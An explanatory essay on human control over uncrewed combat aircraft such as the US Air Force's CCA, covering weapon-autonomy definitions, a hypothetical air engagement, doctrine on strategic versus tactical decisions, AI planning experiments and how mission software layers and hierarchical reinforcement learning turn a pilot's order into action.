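# Human control over autonomous combat aircraft: who decides what when software fights

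## Uncrewed combat aircraft and the decisions in an air engagement

An uncrewed combat aircraft is an armed aircraft with nobody on board. Software flies it and does part of the fighting, while a person on the ground or in another aircraft sets its tasks. The US Air Force calls its uncrewed jets Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) and intends them to fight alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. Anduril Industries builds one type, the FQ-44 Fury, and General Atomics builds the other, the FQ-42 Vengeance. Prototype designations start with Y, as in YFQ-44A. The Air Force ordered both types into production in June 2026 and awarded contracts for their mission software (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). It wants 500 CCAs by 2032, according to a Polish news report, Geekweek's *1000 lojalnych skrzydłowych dla F-35 i F-47*.

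CCA are attractive mainly because they could let an air force field more aircraft. Crewed fighters are expensive and slow to build, and FlightGlobal (2026) describes CCA as a way around both limits. A few F-35s could work with several uncrewed aircraft farther forward, so that an enemy faces many targets at once and fewer pilots are at risk. The first CCA will be limited to firing air-to-air weapons, taking tasks from pilots in other aircraft and sending sensor data back to them. The YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A have both fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force announced the YFQ-44A's shot in July 2026. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reported the YFQ-42A's in November and noted that Turkey and Australia had carried out similar firings with their own aircraft.

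### Drones, missiles and autopilots

The familiar military drone is a remotely piloted aircraft. A pilot and a sensor operator fly an MQ-9 Reaper from the ground after months of training. Software steers the Fury. Centrum.cz's *Dron Fury amerického letectva odpálil ostrou raketu*, a Czech news report, describes the operator's work as assigning tasks, supervising them and stepping in when necessary, while the software handles navigation, obstacles and the flight profile. One person can therefore direct several aircraft, but follows each of them less closely than a Reaper crew follows its one.

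A guided missile also steers itself, but it makes one short flight, usually toward a target a person chose just before launch. An uncrewed combat aircraft carries such missiles and can patrol, wait, turn back and land, so it may be acting on an old order when a target appears.

Crewed fighters already contain a good deal of automation, some of which can override the pilot. On the F-16, Auto GCAS takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft and note that it uses no machine learning. Auto GCAS can control the flight path, but it plays no part in deciding whom the F-16 attacks.

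In a CCA, flight autonomy software flies the aircraft safely, and separate mission autonomy software carries out combat tasks. FlightGlobal reports that in early 2026 the Air Force was testing mission software from Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, and that each firm said its product could run on either aircraft. Errors in the two kinds of software have different consequences. In April 2026 a Vengeance crashed because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Centrum.cz. A comparable error in mission software could fire a missile at an aircraft that nobody meant to attack.

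### One engagement, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a fighter pilot leads four armed uncrewed aircraft that are guarding a tanker, a large, vulnerable aircraft that refuels others in flight. Radar picks up four unidentified tracks approaching the tanker from 60 km away. A track is the path that a computer pieces together from repeated detections of one object. An airliner route runs nearby, and enemy jamming may cut the data link between the pilot and one of the uncrewed aircraft.

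The case is slightly ahead of current practice. Centrum.cz reports an Anduril official as saying that the Fury has flown with F-35s but that the F-35s did not control it. Tasking from the cockpit is still in development. General Atomics has demonstrated something similar with an F-35 and an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger.

If the four tracks fly at 900 km/h, or 15 km a minute, they reach the tanker in four minutes. If they are fighters whose missiles have a useful range of 40 km, they can shoot after 80 seconds. Everything described below has to happen within that time, unless the pilot moves the tanker or the escorts to gain more.

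Air forces divide an attack into a sequence called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means detecting that something is there. This requires deciding where to point the sensors and which faint returns to investigate. In the tanker case, the pilot has probably left most of these decisions to software.

Fixing a contact means establishing where it is and what it is. The first grave decision is whether it is hostile. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio challenge, so a correct answer marks a friend. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, a friend with broken equipment, or a civilian without military codes. Airliners broadcast civil signals and tend to hold a steady height and course, which helps identify them, but a transponder can fail and a crew can turn to avoid a storm. The person or program that judges whether an aircraft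 is hostile therefore has to weigh several pieces of evidence and decide how much is enough.

Tracking keeps that identification attached to the right aircraft. If one of the four tracks crosses an airliner's path, the computer may swap the two labels and attach a correct identification to the wrong aircraft, so someone must be ready to question it.

The targeting step is to decide whether anyone may attack the aircraft, and with what. This depends partly on the rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. Commanders above the pilot's level write them, within legal and political limits. The rules commonly allow an attack if a higher authority has declared the other side's forces hostile, or if the aircraft has attacked or shown that it is about to. In open war, the tanker's escorts may need only to establish that the four tracks are enemy fighters.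 During a tense peace, the same fighters on the same course might be testing reactions, and the pilot would have to judge their intent. Choosing the weapon also includes deciding which of the four uncrewed aircraft should shoot and checking whether a missile that misses could hit an airliner beyond the target.

Engaging a target requires weapons-release authority, the power to decide whether and when to fire a weapon at that target if the rules of engagement permit the attack. A senior commander can keep this authority or delegate it to the pilot. This step also includes the decision to stop an attack, which must be made in time. The aircraft that launches an AIM-120 can send it corrections early in its flight, but the missile uses its own radar for the last stretch, and by then a pilot who has noticed a mistake can do little about it.

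The next step is to assess whether the missile hit, whether the target needs another, and whether the fight is over. If two of the four tracks turn away, they may be leaving or setting up a second approach, and an order to protect the tanker does not determine whether to chase them.

A pilot's contribution to these decisions depends on distance. Within visual range, pilots may be able to recognise an aircraft by its shape, but they then have seconds to manoeuvre and shoot. Beyond visual range, they rely on sensors and missiles, and at 60 km the tanker's defenders are well beyond it. A computer builds the pilot's display from the same radar data that the mission software uses, so a pilot who confirms "hostile" from that display alone adds experience and a sense of context but no independent sight of the target. Some rules of engagement therefore require a visual check before a shot, but then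 somebody has to fly close enough to look, and so gives up the chance to shoot first. Uncrewed aircraft make this drawback easier to accept, because the pilot can send one ahead with a camera for as long as its link works.

### Semi-autonomous, supervised, autonomous

Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The most influential definitions come from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that sets US policy on such weapons.

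Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from a person. An operator-supervised weapon system is an autonomous weapon that a person can watch and stop before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Air Force classifies CCA as semi-autonomous.

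A weapon system can be highly automated and still count as "semi-autonomous". Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the missile to the target. The operator must still choose the target, but that choice can cover more than one aircraft, since the Department of Defense counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft, though not an aircraft model, as a specific target group.

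In the tanker case, the pilot's order determines whether the weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous, although the aircraft, the programs and the missiles may all be the same. If the pilot marks the four tracks as hostile and orders the uncrewed aircraft to attack them, the software assigns the missiles and times the shots, and the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the pilot instead orders an attack on any fighter of a certain model that comes within 50 km of the tanker, the software selects the targets and the weapon is autonomous. The first order does not cover a fifth track that joins the other four, but the second might.

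The definition also depends on what people intend, which makes it less protective than it sounds. The directive treats "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous when crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* likewise excludes such munitions from the autonomous class because a person has designated the target. A missile fired near the airliner route could still lock on to the airliner. The Department of Defense would call that an unintended engagement, and the weapon would remain semi-autonomous.

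Engineers often use a second vocabulary, which describes where the person stands in relation to a cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Hobbs and Li define its three positions:

- A person is *in the loop* when the system takes no action without that person's approval. This suits decisions that leave time to evaluate what the machine recommends, such as planning a route.
- A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person receives updates and gives guidance. It suits decisions that come too fast for approval one by one.
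- A person is *out of the loop* when the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial instructions. It may suit places where regular communication is impossible.

Both sets of labels mislead when people apply them to whole aircraft, as the July test of the YFQ-44A illustrates. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that Anduril's software searched for the target, locked on and computed an intercept course; a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire; and the computer then released the missile. The supervisor was in the loop for the decision to fire and at most on the loop for the other functions. The test could reveal little about identification because the target was digital and the missile inert (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*).

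The Air Force's own account of the test, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), states that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the release decision stays exclusively with a human operator. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the operator approves each release and the software does everything else. They are also compatible, though less clearly, if the operator approves a set of conditions in advance and the software fires when it finds them met. How much the operator decides depends on whether a "parameter" may be a single track or any aircraft inside a given area.

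Older weapons have the same ambiguity. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that many existing systems meet more than one US definition depending on their operating mode. Its example is the C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) adds that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that have existed for decades. For its approval process, the Department of Defense labels whole systems and treats one with both modes as autonomous. This is a sensible way to decide who must review a weapon, but the label doesn't show what the pilot did in a particular attack.

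A description by function is more useful. For one of the uncrewed aircraft guarding the tanker, a plausible arrangement would be this:

| Function | Pilot's place while the link works | Pilot's place after the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft stable and clear of others | Out of the loop | Out of the loop |
| Following the four tracks | On the loop | Out of the loop |
| Judging a track hostile | In the loop | The pilot's last judgement stands, or software makes a new one |
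| Choosing a missile and a firing position | On the loop | Out of the loop |
| Releasing the missile | In the loop | No release, or release under an earlier order |
| Breaking off the attack | On the loop | Out of the loop |

The last column matters because jamming is an ordinary part of war. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the US directive argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish weapons that finish an attack after losing their operator from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. An aircraft that loses its link ten seconds after the pilot has marked a target belongs to the first group. If it loses the link before the pilot has marked anything, it can hold its fire and leave a gap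 in the tanker's defence, or it can select a target itself. The Air Force promises in its notice that a human operator will keep command of the aircraft "at all times", but the operator does not keep command in either case.

The pilot has to settle, for each aircraft and partly in advance, who decides whether the tracks are hostile, whether the rules permit an attack, which weapon to use, when to fire and when to stop. Software could make any of these decisions. Which of them must stay with a person, and what would give that person a real role in them?

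## What "strategic" and "tactical" mean in air combat

"Strategic" and "tactical" have several meanings in air combat, which complicates the common proposal that people keep the strategic decisions and leave the tactical ones to machines. In military doctrine, the terms rank decisions by their place in a war. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, makes a similar-looking distinction between higher-level and lower-level functions within a single air fight. Engineers tend to sort decisions by how far ahead the decision-maker has to look. Choosing a target can count as strategic or tactical, depending on which distinction is used.

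### The levels of war

US doctrine distinguishes three levels of war. According to *AFDP 1*, the U.S. Air Force's basic doctrine, the strategic level covers why a conflict takes place and with what means. The operational level covers which courses of action forces follow, in what order and for how long. The tactical level covers how forces produce the effects the campaign needs.

The Mitchell Institute (2023), a US air power think tank, gives examples of command at each level. At the strategic level, the president or the secretary of defense directs the armed forces to undertake a campaign, or Congress declares war. At the operational level, the officer in charge of the air campaign issues an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions. At the tactical level, trained personnel direct particular actions.

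In the tanker case, a government has decided whether its country is at war, and an air commander's staff has put the tanker and its escorts in that part of the sky. Almost everything after the four tracks appear is tactical. The pilot makes three tactical decisions when judging a track hostile, picking it as a target and ordering the shot. An error in any of them could kill a planeload of passengers, but they are still tactical because the levels are based on a decision's place in the war, not its moral gravity.

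Doctrine recognises that a tactical act can have strategic consequences. If one of the tanker's escorts shot down an airliner during a tense peace, it could start a war. For such cases the U.S. Air Force allows a higher commander to take over decisions that would normally belong to people closer to the fight, though the decisions remain tactical. Its examples include high-value targets, politically sensitive operations and nuclear weapons, and it accepts some loss of tactical efficiency. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-70, Strategic Attack* makes a similar allowance for attacks that need very precise timing when intelligence is changing quickly.

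A senior person can therefore make tactical decisions, sometimes with bad results. In 1972 Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha planned most of the B-52 missions in a bombing campaign over North Vietnam. It sent successive formations in from the same direction and at the same altitude, barred crews from taking evasive action during the bomb run and told them how steeply to bank after releasing their weapons. North Vietnam's defences shot down or damaged 24 B-52s. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) uses the episode as a warning against withholding authority that crews need.

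### Mission command

Air forces have long tried to combine central direction with freedom for the people who fly, traditionally under the formula "centralised control, decentralised execution". One air commander allocated all the aircraft, so that they weren't scattered among ground units, and subordinates carried out the missions. In 2021 the U.S. Air Force changed the formula to "centralised command, distributed control, decentralised execution", according to its *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command, airpower evolution*. Under distributed control, dispersed headquarters can plan and coordinate by themselves, which matters if an enemy can cut their communications. A later revision, described in *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal, resilient force*, builds on the same framework.

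The philosophy behind the formula is mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and they work out how. The 2023 publication gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when a US wing in Turkey received an order with three broad tasks: attack Iraq's northern air bases, tie down Iraqi ground forces near the Turkish border, and attack nuclear, biological and chemical facilities in northern Iraq. The wing's commander, Brigadier General Lee Downer, chose how to carry them out, and the wing flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. His superiors kept authority over his plans and occasionally gave him a specific task.

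Keeping authority at too high a level can endanger lives. In March 1994 Bosnian Serb artillery fired on French peacekeepers near Bihac. Two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the call for help, but the UN official whose approval they needed took several hours to decide while he looked for a political solution. Many French soldiers were injured in the meantime. By the time he agreed, around midnight, the aircraft were having trouble with the weather, communications and finding the targets again, and the mission ended without an attack.

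This can look like a case for delegating to software. A pilot who tells four uncrewed aircraft to protect a tanker specifies what to do and leaves them to determine how. Under the doctrine, commanders can also grant authority that depends on conditions, and units are expected to keep fighting after they lose contact with headquarters. An aircraft authorized to fire under certain conditions, with or without a link, seems to fit this model of a subordinate.

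But mission command requires subordinates to understand the purpose of an operation well enough to depart from their orders when the situation changes, and that understanding is hard to build into a program. If Downer had learned that the Iraqi air force had abandoned a base, he could have sent his aircraft elsewhere without asking. Software that receives "protect the tanker" as a list of conditions can satisfy every condition after the purpose has lapsed, for example because a ceasefire began ten minutes earlier. The U.S. Air Force also tells commanders that they may keep authority when subordinates lack the ability, knowledge, information or awareness to decide, and that they can delegate authority but never responsibility. Mission command therefore supports delegation to software only as far as someone has shown that the software meets the standard for a human subordinate.

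### DARPA's division of an air fight

DARPA announced its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019. The programme aimed to increase pilots' trust in combat software and started with dogfights, in which aircraft manoeuvre against each other within visual range. DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) says dogfights will probably be rare in future. Dogfights still made a good test because the objective is clear, the outcome is measurable and the aircraft have known physical limits. New fighter pilots also learn to dogfight early, partly to earn trust.

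The programme's manager at the time, Lieutenant Colonel Dan Javorsek, wanted AI to handle split-second manoeuvring while pilots directed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft. DARPA called such pilots "mission battle commanders", who would focus on the wider battle while each aircraft fought its own part of it.

DARPA's *ACE*, the agency's summary of the programme, divides the work as follows:

- **Higher-level functions**, which a person may perform: developing an overall engagement strategy, selecting and prioritising targets, and determining the best weapon or effect.
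- **Lower-level functions**, which the software performs: the details of aircraft manoeuvre and engagement tactics.

"Strategy" in the first list means a plan for one fight. The tanker's pilot might send all four uncrewed aircraft straight at the tracks, or hold two back in case more appear. DARPA calls this a choice of engagement strategy, while military doctrine treats it as an ordinary tactical decision. Choosing a target and choosing a weapon are also tactical decisions in doctrine, far below the strategic level of war, although DARPA counts them as "higher-level" work.

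DARPA's division gives the pilot a lot to do, and more as the group grows, because someone who directs ten aircraft has to choose targets for all ten. But according to the summary, a person "may" perform the higher-level functions, so the design allows but does not require human control of them. The summary also puts weapons-release authority in neither list. The Air Force's statement that a human operator will make each CCA's release decision is therefore a separate commitment, which the Air Force could drop without any change to DARPA's scheme.

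### Planning horizons

In engineering, a planning horizon is how far ahead a program plans. A route planner may plan an hour ahead, while the program that keeps an aircraft level plans a second or less ahead. Many planners calculate a series of actions up to the horizon, carry out the first one, then recalculate with new data. People who build these systems often call the slower planner "strategic" and the faster one "tactical", without reference to war aims.

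For software that learns by trial and error, the horizon often depends on a number called the discount factor, written γ and set a little below 1. The program receives a score for good results, and a result k decisions ahead counts γᵏ times as much as the same result now. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of how many decisions ahead the program looks. If γ is 0.99 and the program makes ten decisions a second, that is about 100 decisions, or ten seconds.

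That may be enough for a turning fight. In the tanker case, the approaching aircraft could fire in 80 seconds, or 800 decisions from now. With the same settings, a missile launch at that moment would count for about one three-thousandth of a launch now, so the program would gain almost nothing by preparing for it. Designers can raise γ or put a slower planner above the fast one. Combat software usually has several layers, but each layer must still be given its objectives.

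Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, apply a similar distinction to teams of people and machines. They use "tactical autonomy" for systems that make real-time decisions in changing conditions, and "strategic autonomy" for planning that considers long-term goals, resources and the overall mission. But they also define strategic autonomy as the freedom of a nation or organisation to choose its broad security goals, which is a political idea with no particular timescale. A pilot's plan for the next ten minutes fits neither definition well. In the teams they describe, people are responsible for the overall mission and the high-level decisions, and the machines perform assigned tasks. An assigned task could be to photograph a runway or to find and attack whatever is parked on it.

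A decision's time horizon helps show whether software can handle it, since a machine reacts faster than a person and a person may plan further ahead, but it doesn't show how important the decision is. A schedule for refuelling aircraft over the next six hours has a long horizon and hardly needs a general's attention, while a decision to fire takes a second and soon can't be reversed.

### The same decisions under all three uses

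The table sorts the decisions in the tanker case under each meaning. DARPA does not discuss this case, and the entries follow its two lists as literally as possible. The horizons are approximate.

| Decision | Level of war | DARPA's division | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to fight the other state | Strategic | Outside it | Months or years |
| What the rules of engagement permit | Strategic and operational | Outside it | Weeks or months |
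| Sending the tanker and its escorts to this area | Operational | Outside it | Hours or days |
| Defending the tanker where it is, or moving it away | Tactical | Higher-level | Minutes |
| Judging a track hostile | Tactical | Not listed | Seconds or minutes |
| Choosing which track to attack first | Tactical | Higher-level | Seconds or minutes |
| Choosing the missile | Tactical | Higher-level | Seconds |
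| Manoeuvring into a firing position | Tactical | Lower-level | Seconds or less |
| Releasing the missile | Tactical | Not listed | Seconds |
| Chasing the two aircraft that turn away | Tactical | Higher-level | Minutes |

Doctrine classes seven of the ten decisions as tactical. DARPA assigns four of those seven to the level where a person may decide and only one, manoeuvring, to the software. It does not list the other two, identifying a target as hostile and taking the shot, which are the ones most people would worry about. One could argue, though, that selecting a target includes judging it hostile.

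The sentence "people keep the strategic decisions" can therefore describe very different arrangements. An air force that uses "strategic" in the levels-of-war sense could order the uncrewed aircraft to attack any fighter of a certain model within 50 km of the tanker. People would have decided on the war, the rules and the mission, as the air force promised, but the software would select every target, which would make the aircraft an autonomous weapon system.

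If an air force uses "strategic" to mean DARPA's higher-level functions and reserves those for people, it would have to let the pilot choose the targets. The pilot would mark the four tracks, rank them and pick the missiles, and the software would fly the intercept. This is much closer to a semi-autonomous weapon system. The pilot may have little time to choose well, but the choice could be examined afterwards.

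If the air force uses "strategic" and "tactical" to refer to planning horizon, the enemy can affect which decisions the person makes. If jamming hides the four tracks until they are 45 km from the tanker, the pilot has 20 seconds instead of 80, and a decision the pilot would have had time to make passes to the software without anyone changing a rule or an order.

Anyone who hears the sentence should ask who chooses the target. Some scholars would reject the doctrinal reading on this point. Heather Roff, for example, argues that a machine that draws up its own target list is doing more than tactics.

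One scheme for the Royal Australian Air Force classifies autonomy by where a decision-maker's freedom comes from. At system level, senior leaders set the policy and direction that allow decisions at lower levels. Under delegated autonomy, an automated process follows set rules when it receives no further input. Operational and tactical autonomy gives people the freedom to carry out a commander's intent, while automated processes carry out the same intent within restrictions. In the tanker case, an uncrewed aircraft that loses its link after the pilot has marked a track has delegated autonomy, and a pilot who loses contact with headquarters has tactical autonomy.

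This division helps separate a pilot's discretion from a program's, which the word "tactical" alone does not. However, it groups the campaign commander with the pilot, and it doesn't by itself determine which decisions the set rules may cover. For example, a rule to return home and a rule to attack any fighter both count as delegated.

### Are machines fit for tactics only?

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy and psychology, justifies the division between strategy and tactics in his book *I, Warbot* by arguing that machines are good at tactics and bad at strategy. His argument, as Salisbury (2021) describes it in *Warbots*, a review of the book, relies on three kinds of creativity that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished.

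Exploratory creativity means finding new possibilities within a known set of rules. Computers are very good at this because they can search far more options than a person can. Software might find an angle of approach to the four fighters that no pilot would try. Combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas in new ways. Payne thinks machines only appear to do this, by searching through combinations that people had overlooked. Transformational creativity changes the rules or the problem itself, as when a commander realises that the four fighters are there to provoke a shot and sends the tanker home. Payne thinks machines lack this kind of creativity and that strategy depends on it.

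Salisbury gives two further reasons. Nobody can write a program that covers every strategic eventuality, because war has no fixed rules or agreed score. Strategic decisions also involve ethics, emotion and the unpredictability of other people. He illustrates the danger with VRYAN, a Soviet computer model that processed more than 40,000 measures to warn of an American nuclear strike. Officials were tempted to rely on its assessments without fully understanding them.

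Some of this is out of date. Salisbury illustrates how narrow machines are by saying that a chess program would be useless at Go, and the review describes game-playing programs as checking every possible outcome. Go has too many positions for that, and the programs that beat its champions had learned which moves were worth examining. Since then, general-purpose language models have come to write code, summarise intelligence and draft plans without a separate program for each task, so arguments based on what machines cannot do need checking every year or so.

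Payne's other reasons also apply below the strategic level. The tanker's pilot may have to judge whether four crews mean to attack or are only testing reactions, and other people's unpredictability matters as much there as in any cabinet decision. By Payne's reasoning, a machine should be bad at this judgement. Yet the review lists targeting enemy forces among the tactical tasks that suit AI. Calculation may be enough to find and track a target, but deciding that it is a target often requires the kind of judgement Payne reserves for strategy.

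Payne would also limit what machines can do at the tactical level. The first of his three rules for a "warbot" is that it should kill only those its commander wants it to kill, and as humanely as possible. The second, which is essentially mission command, requires it to understand the commander's intentions and pursue them creatively. He acknowledges a tension, because a machine that keeps checking what its commander wants is slow, but one that improvises may misunderstand.

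The Air Force has since tested AI on battle planning. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second tested software for "match effectors", the planners' term for choosing the best available weapon for a target. BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone. The experiment gave software a part in choosing weapons, one of the higher-level functions that DARPA had suggested for the pilot.

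According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were about as accurate as people. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the service believed one adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. The developers had worked on the software for only two weeks. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes that such software also tends to produce plausible but false output.

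The figures support Payne's view that machines are good at tactics, though they come from the service that wants the tools. With 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, the officer who still makes the decision has 300 to consider for each problem. Reviewing them at one minute each would take five hours, so in practice the officer will look at the few that the software ranks highest.

The third experiment, in September, moved from matching weapons to drawing up courses of action. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems produced viable options in tens of seconds, where people had needed minutes or tens of minutes. According to Air Force figures cited in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026), the human planners typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of the options they considered were viable and tactically valid. If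 people do this badly under pressure, keeping the work in their hands has a real disadvantage.

These results undermine the simple rule that people plan and machines execute. They don't refute Payne's view of strategy, because battle managers in DASH were given their objectives. The software had to work out how to strike targets within an existing fight, and evaluators could check whether an aircraft had the range or carried the right weapon. There is no such check for whether a country should accept the loss of a tanker to avoid a wider war.

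Wargames in which a language model plays a national leader and chooses between escalation and compromise are also an imperfect test, because somebody has to decide how the other side reacts and which outcome counts as a win. A model that plays well may have learned what the game's designers expect of leaders, and there are few real wars against which to check those expectations. The people who wrote the model's instructions would also have set its war aims. Good play would still weaken Payne's claim that machines can't reason about strategy, but it wouldn't settle who should choose the war aims. That is a question of authority, and a government could keep the choice for itself even if a machine argued the case better.

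## How software turns a pilot's order into action

A pilot's order to an uncrewed aircraft may be three words long. Several programs turn it into a plan, a manoeuvre and a stream of control signals, and each program fills in details that the pilot left out, which can include whom to shoot at.

### The layers

The bottom layer of software is flight autonomy, which handles take-offs, flight paths and landings. Mission autonomy sits above it. Shield AI claims that its mission program, Hivemind, can reroute an aircraft around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and finish a mission without human intervention (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, 2026). The company also says that Hivemind "assumes the role of a human pilot or operator" (The Aviationist, *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on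 CCAs*, 2026). Pilots and operators do much more than steer, and the phrase does not specify how much of their work the program takes over.

The top layer is the pilot's interface. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that work so far has centred on touchscreen tablets in the cockpit. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in Air Force acquisition, wants the interface to be as simple to use as a phone because he fears that pilots will otherwise be overwhelmed by data. But a simple screen gives the pilot few choices, so its designers have to make the others in advance.

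Orders sent this way are broad. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions, and the aircraft's software worked out the manoeuvres and the simulated combat tasks, according to Executive Gov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Part of an order can also be set before take-off. Ryan (2026) reports in *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* that the US Navy has tested an MQ-20 with a direct connection between human mission planning and autonomous flight. With such a connection, a planner's settings could affect what the aircraft does when the pilot presses "protect" hours later.

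### Swapping the software

Mission software connects to the aircraft through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a US government-owned standard that every supplier of mission autonomy must follow. The Air Force published it in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). In February the service had announced the first pairings, with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind on the YFQ-44A. General Atomics switched Sidekick on from a ground console, and the software carried out commands from a ground operator for more than four hours.

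The Air Force's main motive for a common standard is commercial. The standard keeps it from depending on one supplier and lets it put the best program on any aircraft that complies. The standard also helps human control, because the Air Force could require the same permission step from every supplier and replace a program that handles orders badly without replacing the aircraft.

The drawback is that pilots can no longer predict an aircraft's behavior from its type. Two FQ-42s guarding the tanker might run different programs, or different versions of one program. Told to "protect the tanker", one might stay close while the other flew out to meet the four tracks. A standard can ensure that both aircraft receive the order, but they will interpret it the same way only if someone has defined "protect" in enough detail and tested both programs against the definition. Updates also make behavior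 harder to predict, because pilots' experience is with the previous version. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* quotes an official who wants to "iterate tactics and capabilities across the fleet" quickly, but a faulty tactic would spread just as fast.

The same program can behave differently on different hardware. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, ran the same neural networks with the same inputs on two kinds of graphics processor. The outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because the processors rounded numbers differently. The program acted 50 times a second, so the differences accumulated, and it lost some simulated fights that it would otherwise have won.

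A change of airframe makes a larger difference. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) trained a program for combat beyond visual range on a simulated F-16, then moved it without retraining to four aircraft types it had never flown. Each type had a flight controller adapted to it. The program worked on all four and won 45.5 per cent of its fights on average. That is a respectable result for a transfer experiment, but it suggests that an air force should test each pairing of program and airframe separately.

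A Boeing official says in Aviation Week's *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S* that US and Australian fighter pilots will be technically able to take turns controlling the same MQ-28, the company's uncrewed jet. If the two countries' rules of engagement differ, the limits stored in the aircraft would have to change when control passed from one country's pilot to the other's.

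### Hierarchical reinforcement learning

Published research on air combat describes in detail one way software can turn a general aim into rudder movements. The studies use simulations, and Sidekick and Hivemind may work differently.

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The result is a policy, a rule that links what the software observes to what it does. Training one policy for a whole air battle is hard because it has to learn how to fly and when to retreat at the same time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the task between an upper and a lower policy. The upper policy picks a goal or a ready-made behaviour, called an option. The lower policy picks the control actions that carry it out, and does so many times before the upper policy chooses again.

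In simple notation:

- π_h(c | z) is the probability that the upper policy picks option c when it observes z.
- π_c(a | o) is the probability that the lower policy for option c picks action a when it observes o.
- β_c(s) is the probability that option c ends when the situation is s.

Each policy learns to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is its reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Researchers usually train the lower policies first, freeze them, then train the upper policy to choose among them.

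The notation has no separate symbol for a pilot's order. Engineers can let the pilot choose c in place of the upper policy, include the order in z, or remove some options from the list. The pilot can't change the reward in flight, because the policies have already learned from it. If the reward favoured kills over caution, the program already tends to favour them when it receives the order.

Pope and colleagues, then mostly at Lockheed Martin, built an early example for DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated one-on-one dogfights between F-16s. Their upper policy chose among three lower policies ten times a second. One lower policy manoeuvred to get behind the opponent, and the other two took shots, one aggressively and one cautiously. The program beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 and came second in the tournament. It received the exact positions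 of both aircraft, and it never had to choose a target because it faced only one opponent.

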